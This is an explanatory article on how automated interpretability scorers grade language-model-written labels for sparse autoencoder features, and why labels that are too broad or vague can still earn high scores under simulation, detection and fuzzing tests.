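# Why automated scorers reward broad or vague labels for neural network features

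## What does an automated scorer measure when it grades a label?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another. These parts are usually the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero at any one time. Each position in the list is a feature, which is active on a piece of text when its number is above zero. Some features are active on text that has something obvious in common, such as female pronouns or web addresses that contain a query, so a short phrase can serve as the feature's label. Papers also call the label an explanation, an interpretation or a description.

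One autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to read through, so researchers use one language model, the explainer, to write the labels and a language model, the scorer, to test them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) described the first system of this kind, built at OpenAI for neurons, the ordinary units of a network. That system could give a high score to a label that was too broad, an error that later work has focused on. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported that one neuron was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label that covered every use of "stop" got a high score.

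### From passages to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the process with a real feature in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and recorded where each feature was active. The passages that activated this feature included "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". In the standard set-up, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Its label for this feature began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and later mentioned returns and reversals.

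The scorer then received the label and a few new passages, among them "We needed to go back" and "baritone Christopher Dylan", without any record of where the feature was active. It answered one for each passage where it predicted the feature would be active and zero for the rest. The score comes from comparing these answers with the recorded activity. The scorer can be the same model as the explainer in a new conversation, as in many of these experiments. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different developers each wrote labels and tested the other's.

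The yes-or-no question about whole passages is one of three common tasks. The oldest is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced. The scorer uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token in a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes a stricter test, also from Bills and colleagues, that replaces the real values in the running model with the predicted ones and measures how far the model's output shifts. That test was too resource-intensive for general use. In its announcement of the method, OpenAI says a score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". More than 1,000 of the 307,200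 neurons in GPT-2 XL had a label that scored at least 0.8.

The example of the returning and retreating passages uses detection. Paulo and colleagues call this task more forgiving than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to find the token that activates the feature. It is also at least five times cheaper. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the range of activation strength, and 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 passages of each kind and records the scorer's degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. The resulting score is an AUROC, the share of all pairs of one active and one inactive passage in which the scorer rated the active one higher, with ties counting half.

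In fuzzing, the scorer is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, marking the right tokens in five and the wrong ones in two. Fuzzing is close to simulation because it tests the label on individual tokens. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, compared with 0.44 between detection and simulation. But when EleutherAI inspected individual features, it found that the scorer did very badly on the wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong tokens had been picked at random.

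Fuzzing and detection can give the same label very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, where guessing would give about 0.5. When "is" was marked in a sentence, the scorer could confirm that it was the right kind of verb. Without the mark, the label gave the scorer little help in identifying sentences that activate the feature, because many sentences contain such a verb and the feature is active in only some of them.

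The score depends as much on the choice of passages as on the task. Simulation scores normally use top-and-random sampling, which mixes the passages that activate the feature most strongly with random ones. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took the 20 strongest fragments for each feature, gave five to the explainer, and scored the label on another five of the strongest plus five random ones. (Even the random fragments had to show some variation in the feature's activity.) The ten scored fragments had 64 tokens each, and a purely random sample of 640 tokens would contain strong activations of only the most common features. The researchers considered random text the better test given enough of it, and their scores on random fragments alone were significantly lower. Paulo and colleagues accept the mixture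 as a way to steady the estimate with little computation but note that it introduces bias. It also includes few passages that could show that a label is too broad.

### The label as a classifier

All three tasks treat the label as a prediction. Paulo and colleagues say a label should work as a binary classifier that separates activating from non-activating text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treat a label as a set of strings, and the label is true of a neuron if the neuron is active on all of those strings and no others. A label can therefore fail in two ways, and the label "days of the week" for one GPT-2 XL neuron failed in both. The neuron was active in a sentence about a class on Wednesday, but it did not respond to "Thursday" in another sentence, even though the label covers that word (a false positive). It was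 also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which mentions no day (a false negative).

This reading applies to labels that describe what activates a feature. Other labels describe how a feature affects the model's output. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes the two because they predict different things.

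Suppose the explainer had labelled the feature for returning and retreating "words for movement", and the scorer applied this label to 100 passages, 10 of which activate the feature. That share is far higher than in ordinary text, where Paulo and colleagues estimate that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label covers the passage | 9 (true positives, TP) | 18 (false positives, FP) | 27 |
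| Label does not cover it | 1 (false negative, FN) | 72 (true negatives, TN) | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 18 false positives might be passages about trains leaving and children running, in which nothing goes back. The one false negative might be a passage about the term "regression", which the scorer did not classify as a movement word. The usual measures all come from the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

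| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of activating passages that the label covers | TP / (TP + FN) = 9/10 | 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of covered passages that activate the feature | TP / (TP + FP) = 9/27 | 0.33 |
| True-negative rate | Share of non-activating passages that the label excludes | TN / (TN + FP) = 72/90 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | Share of all passages judged correctly | (TP + TN) / all = 81/100 | 0.81 |
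| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and true-negative rate | (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 | 0.85 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 18/37 | 0.49 |

Two thirds of what this label covers is wrong, yet its balanced accuracy is 0.85, while its F1 is 0.49. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so the label's poor precision lowers its F1. Balanced accuracy doesn't include precision. EleutherAI still had a good reason to use balanced accuracy. Its detection sets held 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones, so a label that fitted any text would have had an accuracy of 0.71 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no better than guessing.

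A score's name may not match its formula. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score used in SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, as the "average precision" of the judge's prediction, but the formula it gives is plain accuracy. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores each label on four active and four inactive passages with a harmonic mean that resembles F1 but uses the true-negative rate in place of precision, alongside recall. For the counts above, this score is 0.85, while F1 is 0.49.

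### Terms that change their meaning

In statistics, "specificity" means the true-negative rate, but in everyday use it means how narrow a description is. Paulo and colleagues use both senses within a few lines when they say that labels written from the strongest passages have "higher specificity, but lower sensitivity" and are also "more concise and specific". A narrow label often has a higher true-negative rate because it excludes more, but a broad label can have a high one too. For example, "words for movement" is a broad description of a feature for going back, yet it excludes 80% of the inactive passages. Calling the statistical quantity the true-negative rate leaves "specific" free for its ordinary sense.

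Recall and precision are more confusing, because they swap values when the truth and the prediction switch roles. The tables above treat the feature's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction. One could equally treat the concept in the label as the truth and ask how well the feature detects it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call the choice arbitrary and note that published work has used both approaches. Under the second approach, 27 passages contain words for movement and the feature is active on nine of them, so recall is 0.33. The feature is active on ten passages in total, and nine contain such words, so precision is 0.90. False positives become false negatives and vice versa, which leaves accuracy and F1 unchanged but lowers balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.66. If one paper reports low precision and another reports low recall, both may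 therefore have found the same fault, a label that covers too much.

### Broad labels and vague labels

A broad label has a clear meaning but covers much more text than the feature responds to. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small language models, and found that 101 of them had the label "plural nouns". It is easy to tell whether a sentence contains a plural noun. But the experts noted that some of these features are active in algebra or scientific writing, and for those features the label also covers plural nouns in writing about cookery and sport.

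With a vague label, it is hard to decide whether a text fits at all. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues' explainer produced a label about tokens that "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". Almost any English sentence might fit, depending on how the reader interprets "often". This label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, hardly above the median of 0.51 for labels assigned to features at random. When the explainer saw only the strongest passages for the same feature, it wrote a label about descriptions of food, which scored 0.89 on both. Vagueness alone therefore does not guarantee a good score, but two scorers could interpret a vague label differently and get different counts in the two-by-two table.

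Even careful wording can be vague. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and remarked that explanations "often need their own explanations". They removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets, which makes their error counts cleaner but means the counts don't reflect this vagueness.

A label can be both too broad and vague. Paulo and colleagues call the label about linking verbs too vague, but its first half is clear enough and covers too many sentences. The rest, "often in a formal or descriptive tone", is vague. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) treats breadth and vagueness separately in its instructions to a model that judges labels. A "useful but moderately broad" label can earn three points, and an unusably broad one gets one point. A separate line tells the judge to be cautious with words such as "things" and "terms".

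Moderately broad labels can reasonably earn points, because a general label is correct when the feature is just as general. Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. For a neuron active only on the pets, the label "animal" is too broad, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. If the neuron were active on all six pictures, "animal" would be exact, and "pet" would miss half of what activates it. "Plural nouns" can likewise be the right label, since the experts' notes describe one of the 101 features as active in any syntactic position. Judging whether a label is too broad requires passages that the label covers and a record of whether the feature is active on them, because the wording alone doesn't show how general the feature is.

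## Why can a label that is too broad score well?

The neuron that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "can't" is an early example of the problem. Leo Gao found it while working on OpenAI's original labelling system, and OpenAI credits him as the first to notice that the labels were too broad. A year later, he and his colleagues explained in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that a label for every "stop" scored so well because the simulation score depends disproportionately on recall.

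A label that is too broad can score well because of how the passages are chosen. In a top-and-random set, the strongly activating passages contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", and the random ones rarely contain "stop" in any sense. A scorer that predicts activity on every "stop" is therefore almost always right, since the set rarely includes phrases like "bus stop" or "stop the car", where it would be wrong. EleutherAI also notes that a scorer could mark "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation.

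Suppose the test set has ten fragments of 64 tokens each, and the neuron is either on or off. Five of the fragments contain one active "stop" each, three after "don't" and two after "can't". The correct label gets a correlation of 1. The label "stop", which is too broad, also gets 1 if no random fragment contains the word, and still gets 0.91 if one does. The label "stop" after "don't", which is too narrow, gets only 0.77 because it misses two of the five active tokens, even though the neuron is active everywhere the label predicts.

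In ordinary text, the narrow label would score higher instead. When activity is rare, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. If only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", the broad label has a precision of 0.1 and a correlation of about 0.32, while the narrow label's correlation stays at about 0.77.

Gao and colleagues added that this failure gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become sparser and more specific. A small autoencoder might have a single feature for "stop", which the label "stop" describes exactly. A larger one might have separate features for "don't stop", for bus stops and for orders to halt. The label "stop" covers all the text that activates each of them, so its recall stays perfect while its precision falls. Testing on random passages doesn't reveal this drop in precision. Paulo and colleagues explain that the token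 is unlikely to appear in such passages, so they can't be used to tell whether a feature responds to the token in general or only in a certain context.

This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the published scores are hard to interpret as evidence for or against it. For one model, Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 for an autoencoder with 131,000 features and 0.70 for one with 16,000. The higher score could come from better features or from easier negatives. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure precision directly but found it far too expensive with GPT-4 as the scorer. They instead used labels made of short token patterns with wildcards, which a program can look up in any amount of text. Features were easiest to describe this way in autoencoders with more features and fewer active at once. So sparse features are not always hard to label precisely.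 The scaling argument applies when the label stays broad while the feature becomes narrower.

These methods are still in use. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names two systems as dominant: OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's Delphi, the software that runs detection and fuzzing.

### The effect of the base rate

Detection has the same weakness as simulation. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of passages, all of them about enzymes, and its label is "text about science". The label fits 5% of passages, including every one that activates the feature. In 100,000 passages of ordinary text, the feature is active in 100 and the label fits 5,000, so 4,900 of the label's matches are false positives.

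A balanced test set might contain 100 of the activating passages and 100 random negatives. The label covers about 5% of the negatives, which gives five false positives.

| | Balanced test set | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Active passages | 100 | 100 |
| Inactive passages | 100 | 99,900 |
| False positives | about 5 | 4,900 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| True-negative rate | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.975 | 0.975 |
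| Precision | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| F1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Balanced accuracy is the same in both columns because it doesn't include precision. F1 does, but on the balanced set that precision is wrong because it is calculated as if half of all text activated the feature.

The link between the two columns is a short formula. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of inactive passages that the label covers (1 minus the true-negative rate). Out of *N* passages, *bN* are active and the label covers *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are inactive and the label covers *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the share of covered passages that are active:

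precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For the science label, *r* is 1 and *f* is 0.049. The formula gives 0.95 when *b* is 0.5, but only 0.02 when *b* is 0.001. For a label with perfect recall to be right half the time in ordinary text, *f* would have to be about as small as the base rate, or about one false positive in every 1,000 inactive passages.

The formula also illustrates the scaling argument. Suppose the label still covers 5% of passages but the feature is now active in only 0.01% of them. Precision drops from 2% to 0.2%, while balanced accuracy stays at about 0.975. This base rate is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues write that activating examples make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts.

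The science label does carry information, since a passage about science is 20 times as likely to activate the feature as a random passage. An exact label would identify passages that are 1,000 times as likely to activate it, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.025 higher. The scorer's mistakes can easily hide a difference that small. In Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up, the middle half of the labels scored between 0.63 and 0.85 on detection.

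Real labels can be broad in the same way. Neuronpedia, a public website of features with their labels and scores, describes one feature as being about web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that the feature responds much more narrowly, to the programming language Dart, and that texts written to fit the Neuronpedia label did not activate it at all. Few random passages are about web development, so few random negatives could have shown that the label was too broad. This example was chosen to illustrate the paper's own method, and it doesn't show how common such labels are.

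An explainer's examples often don't show how specific a feature is, and the same arithmetic gives it a reason to guess broadly. If a label is too narrow and misses one activating passage in ten, balanced accuracy falls by 0.05. That is twice the loss from the science label, which is wrong about 98% of the text it covers.

McCann reaches a similar conclusion. If two features have the same label and are active on the same passages of a test set, they must get the same detection-style score, however much they differ elsewhere. A high score for "plural nouns" therefore can't show that the label distinguishes one feature from the others that share it. McCann expects an explainer optimized to score well to produce labels that are true of the whole group. Explainers could be optimized this way, since Paulo and colleagues suggest using the scores as feedback in training. But McCann worked from labels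 written by people and did not test a scorer or an explainer. In the science example, the exact label still gets the highest score, so optimizing for the score would favor broad labels mainly when the explainer is uncertain about the exact label or the scorer is too noisy to detect the difference.

### How many random negatives would be enough?

Suppose a label does better than "text about science" by covering every activating passage in the test and none of 100 random negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 1, but the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate *f* is just under 3%, because a label that covers 3% of inactive text has about a 5% chance of covering none of 100 random negatives. At a base rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a precision of about 3% for a label at that bound, so a label with a perfect score could be wrong about 97 of every 100 passages it covers.

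The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of negatives, assuming perfect recall and a base rate of 0.1%. EleutherAI's detection sets had 20 random negatives, and Paulo and colleagues used 100. *Beyond Token Scale* uses four inactive passages for each label, and the first row shows the result if those four were drawn at random.

| Random negatives, none covered by the label | Highest false-positive rate still compatible (95% bound) | Lowest precision still compatible | Chance that "text about science" covers none of them |
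|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.7% | 37% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% | practically zero |

Averaging over many labels solves only part of this problem. *Beyond Token Scale* averages its score over 1,000 labels, and 4,000 inactive passages are enough to estimate the average true-negative rate closely, but far too few to estimate the rate for any single label well. Even a well-measured average of 0.95 would not show that the labels are specific enough, since the science label has that same rate and is too broad.

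Testing each label on 3,000 negatives is possible but expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with Llama 70b costs $588 for 100,000 features at 100 passages each, and that the price is proportional to the number of passages, so thirty times as many would cost about $17,600. For simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cheaper of their two versions would rise from $31,500 to about $945,000. At a base rate of 0.01%, a precision of 50% would take about 30,000 negatives and cost ten times as much as 3,000. Nearly all of the money would be spent on passages unrelated to the label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* therefore looks for negatives that resemble the activating text.

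### Which broad labels pass which task?

A broad label loses points when the test includes false positives, meaning inputs that match the label but don't activate the feature. Tasks differ in whether they include such inputs, so a label that fails one task can do very well on another.

Suppose a feature that is active only on the full stop in abbreviations such as "Dr." is labelled "punctuation". If one token in eight is a punctuation mark, about 99% of 32-token passages contain at least one. In detection, a scorer that applies the label literally would classify nearly all the random negatives, as well as the activating passages, as matches, so balanced accuracy would be about 0.5.

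In fuzzing, the scorer instead judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The correctly marked passages have marks on full stops, which are punctuation, while the others have marks on random tokens, which are mostly words. With one random mark per passage, the label would wrongly fit one in eight of the incorrectly marked passages, and balanced accuracy would be 0.94. With two marks it would be 0.99, because Paulo and colleagues instruct the scorer to count a passage as correct only if every marked token fits the label. More random marks therefore raise a broad label's score, since a single marked word is enough for the scorer to reject the passage.

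These figures assume that the scorer checks the marks. EleutherAI's scorer did badly on wrongly marked passages, which suggests that it often didn't check the marks, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for it. A scorer that accepts every passage gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 for any label. Paulo and colleagues later reported a median of 0.76 for fuzzing, which shows that their scorer was not generally accepting every passage.

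"Text about science" has the opposite strengths. It passes detection, but it doesn't identify which token in a scientific passage activates the feature. Whether fuzzing catches this kind of broad label depends on where the wrong marks go. EleutherAI put them in activating passages. Those passages are still about science, so the label gives the scorer no basis for rejecting them and should score near 0.5. In more recent versions of the software, the wrong marks go in passages where the feature is inactive. Only about 5% of these are about science, so the same label should pass.

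In simulation, a topic label like "text about science" gets partial credit, though at best it can only separate whole passages from one another. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) calculates the highest score such a prediction can get by giving a hypothetical scorer the true average activity of each passage but no information about individual tokens. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's original release, this scorer would get an average correlation of 0.288, while GPT-4's published predictions got 0.160. Even a rule that predicts activity on every token of the five top passages and nowhere else scored 0.227. A label that named only the topic of those passages could do about as well, if they shared a topic that the random passages lacked.

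Topic labels can score less well on sparser features. Chen repeated the calculation for 49 features of a GPT-2 autoencoder, with about five activating and five random windows for each, and the ceiling averaged only 0.166. If a feature is active on one token in a passage of 64, predicting activity across the whole passage is wrong for the other 63. Simulation therefore guards fairly well against topic labels for sparse features, although it misses "stop".

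The table shows the results expected from a scorer that reads each label literally, based on the design of the tasks rather than on measurements.

| Label and what really activates the feature | Detection, random negatives | Fuzzing, wrong marks in activating passages | Fuzzing, random marks in inactive passages | Simulation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop"; only after "don't" or "can't" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
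| "Text about science"; only enzymes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Partial credit |
| "Punctuation"; only the full stop in abbreviations | Fails | Passes | Passes | Partial credit |

"Stop" passes everywhere because the word is rare. It seldom occurs in a random passage, and a random mark seldom lands on it.

The linking-verb label, which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, is a real example from feature 2 in layer 8 of the larger Gemma autoencoder. Passages that activate the feature include "This is needed because Magento" and "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". The scorer accepted both when the marks were in place but rejected both without them. Without the marks, it also accepted passages that don't activate the feature, such as one that calls something "better in the long run".

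Breadth alone doesn't explain a detection score below 0.5, since a label that was only too broad would also have covered the activating passages. Here the scorer rejected some passages that activate the feature and accepted some that don't. The label's mention of a formal or descriptive tone could lead the scorer to reject some activating passages. In both published examples, "is" comes right after "this", which the label doesn't mention, but two examples are too few to tell whether the feature responds to this pattern.

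Another feature in the same layer shows that fuzzing can miss an error inside the right piece of text. Its label, which describes web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the marks were either on a link or on something that was most likely not a link, so the scorer only had to recognise a link. In simulation, it had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature, which the label doesn't specify.

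A label can also score well on embedding scoring, in which a small model measures how similar a passage is to the label as a whole, but badly on simulation. One label in layer 16, for words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. It was good enough to find passages that mention motion, but not to find the tokens on which the feature was active. In a passage about closing down in three months, the scorer predicted activity on "waited" and on the "to" of "to speak", and missed the real activity in "to close down".

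Disagreements this large are unusual in Paulo and colleagues' data, where fuzzing and detection scores have a rank correlation of 0.73 across 800 labels. EleutherAI's earlier post reported no correlation between them for labels written from random samples of the activating text. Both groups recommend running the two tasks together, because a gap between the scores can show that a label names the right tokens without the right context. Similar scores are weaker evidence, since a label like "stop" would do well on both tasks.

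### Scoring without reading the label

If the inactive passages differ from the activating ones in some obvious way, a scorer may be able to tell them apart with little help from the label. Chen looked for such differences in 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. Each activating passage is a 17-token window around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91.3% of cases.

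Chen's rule uses neither the label nor the text and outputs yes whenever the middle token is marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the label and scored the same passages. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969. Inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9, and this difference also makes it easier for a label like "punctuation" to pass.

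Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version was in use. If the marks on the inactive passages are placed at random, the middle-token rule's score falls to 0.880, still above the language models' scores. The counting rule doesn't depend on the marks' positions. Current versions of Delphi have a different flaw. With the default settings, they mark every inactive passage at the same position, where only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark.

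None of this proves that scorers exploit these patterns. Chen checked three scorers on passages where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, 16 per scorer. Eleven were activating passages without a mark in the middle, and the scorers accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were inactive passages with a mark in the middle, and each scorer rejected all five. A scorer that follows the label would be expected to answer this way, although 16 passages is a small number. It is less clear whether scorers respond to the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where the counting rule also did well, but that could have other causes.

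Paulo and colleagues' randomly assigned labels scored near chance, which also suggests that scorers can't work out the answers from the marks alone. If they could, those labels would have scored well. In Chen's simulation tests on windows cut at random offsets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the label evidently affects the score. But where simple features of the test set already separate active from inactive passages, a label can score well without describing much of the difference.

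### Do scorers read vague labels generously?

So far, the scorer has applied each label literally. But a vague label can be interpreted in more than one way, and a scorer might use that flexibility to give the right answer more often than the wording justifies.

Reading a label loosely does not raise the score by itself. A scorer that accepts 80% of the activating passages and 80% of the random ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Vague wording helps only if the scorer accepts activating passages more often than random ones when the label's fit is unclear, which it could do by comparing passages. In Paulo and colleagues' set-up, the scorer is given five passages at a time. If three of them are about court cases and the label is "terms with a specific meaning", the scorer might take the label to mean legal terms. Scores that rank passages by the scorer's confidence can reward vague labels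 in a similar way, because the label only has to fit the activating passages slightly better than the others.

The examples in the detection scorer's instructions may teach it to accept text that matches only the broad part of a label. The instructions include a sample label, "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", with five passages and the correct answers. The answer is yes for a passage that mentions a tackle and a guard but no tight end, and no for one that mentions a defensive end. In the fuzzing version, marks on "running backs" count as correct for the same label. A scorer could also learn nothing consistent from these examples.

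*SAEVerbalizer* tells its judge to be conservative about phrases such as "important words" and not to reward labels that describe only the topic of a sentence. This precaution suggests that its designers expected generous scoring, but it doesn't measure how a judge behaves without the instruction. There is also some evidence against generous scoring. The vague label about prepositions and articles scored close to chance with Paulo and colleagues' scorer, so any generous reading raised its score little.

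Nobody appears to have published a direct test. One could replace the specific words in high-scoring labels with vague ones such as "various terms" and compare how often the scorer still accepts the activating passages and the random ones. A simpler test would use a label with no content, such as "Various unrelated sentences", which Paulo and colleagues use as the neutral comparison in another of their scoring methods. If a scorer did better than chance on detection with that label, the extra accuracy would have to come from the passages.

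## How often do high-scoring labels turn out to be too broad?

A scorer that can't detect broad labels does little harm if explainers rarely write them. To find out how often they do, researchers have to check high-scoring labels on text that each label covers. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 for labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (the top 0.6%) whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

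### Re-testing 300 labels as classifiers

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each label. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and wrote a sentence around each one. If the neuron was inactive on the word or phrase, that counted as a false positive. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. If it didn't, that counted as a false negative. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

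The labels had a precision of 0.64, meaning the neurons were inactive on about 36% of the examples their labels cover. Recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Many labels were right about the kind of word but too general. One neuron labelled "color-related words" was active on violet and pink but not on magenta. Another, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active in "They blamed themselves" but not in "She prepared herself". A third, whose label covered "most" and other words of comparison, was active in "most people" but not in "the most talented artist".

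The test was lenient in counting a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero. A higher threshold could only have lowered the precision, since it would remove true positives without changing the number of examples the label covers. But the 0.64 figure doesn't measure precision in ordinary text, because GPT-3.5 chose the examples and a rare color counts as much as a common one. If a neuron responds mainly to the common words in its category, its label would be more precise in ordinary text.

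If 0.64 is the mean precision over the 300 labels, at least about 29% of them had a precision below 0.9. At most about 71% can have reached 0.9, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.64 even if all the other labels had a precision of zero. The share below 0.9 could be much larger, although some of those labels may have been wrong rather than too broad.

Labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Excessive breadth therefore seems to be more of a problem for labels that describe a meaning.

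The recall of 0.50 is harder to interpret because it depends on how many activating sentences the test includes that the label doesn't cover. Suppose a neuron is active on 13 of the 20 examples its label covers. Adding 13 such sentences gives a recall of 0.50, and adding 26 gives 0.33. Still, the false negatives show that many labels were incomplete as well as too broad. Most of the missed text had no clear connection with the label but formed a coherent concept of its own, which suggests that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

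Some faulty labels should be broader. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels with false negatives and found at least six whose neuron also responded to the opposite of what the label described. A neuron labelled as responding to small or minor changes was about as active on big or major ones, so a label for changes of any size would have been better. A broader label would not be enough for the "days of the week" neuron, because it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on" and tended to be inactive on days that didn't follow "on".

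### What the other F1 scores mean

The F1 of 0.56 is for single neurons. Huang and colleagues also tested groups of up to 16 neurons with similar labels, using linear probes trained to pick out text that the label covers. Each probe multiplies each neuron's value by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and counts the group as active if the total is above zero. As a control, they repeated every test with neurons drawn at random from a layer.

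| Setting | F1, GPT-4's labels | F1, random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| One neuron with a probe | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Two neurons with a probe | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Four neurons with a probe | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Sixteen neurons with a probe | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The first row shows that the labels carry information, since random pairs scored zero. The rise to 0.73 doesn't mean that the labels describe groups of neurons better, because sixteen random neurons reached 0.69. The probe can evidently find most concepts in almost any group of that size. An F1 near 0.7 may also not be hard to reach, since a probe that was always active would get 0.67 if the label covered half of the test sentences. Huang and colleagues interpret the shrinking difference as a sign that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant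 ones. They report precision and recall only for the first row, so the other F1 scores can't show whether the labels were too broad.

Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so keeping only the highest-scoring ones would not have produced more accurate labels. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to how simulation samples its passages. The correlation doesn't show that simulation scores are uninformative in general, because every label in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1.

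In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. They replaced the values of selected neurons with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. In a hypothetical example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" would output 2001 if the new values came from "The year after 2000 is". The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, selecting neurons by their labels worked no better than selecting them at random. Selecting neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words worked much better. The labels may have done poorly partly because some are very general. About 13% of the labels concern numbers and 9% concern verbs, and Huang and colleagues note that neurons with the same vague label may have different functions. For example, one might detect a number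 while another compares two numbers.

Huang and colleagues also report that more than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's release contain the phrase "related to". In the label "mentions of pizza and related food items", the related items could be pizza ingredients, Italian food in general or both. Other labels name a general category and then a part of it, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which makes it unclear whether the label covers question marks. Such wording makes the labels harder to test, though it doesn't by itself show that any of them are inaccurate.

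### A manual audit of 50 features

In a smaller study from the Fall 2025 round of a research program called SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B by hand. They compared labels produced with Delphi to labels they wrote themselves. To pass, a label had to account for most of the feature's activations, still fit weak activations and edge cases, have clear boundaries, be brief, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

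Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed at least one of these criteria.

| Type of failure | Labels | Share of all 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | 14% | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern at paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | 14% | A feature that anticipates a next word about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | 4% | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
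| Unclear or too long | 3 | 6% | An 89-word label for times and dates in event announcements |

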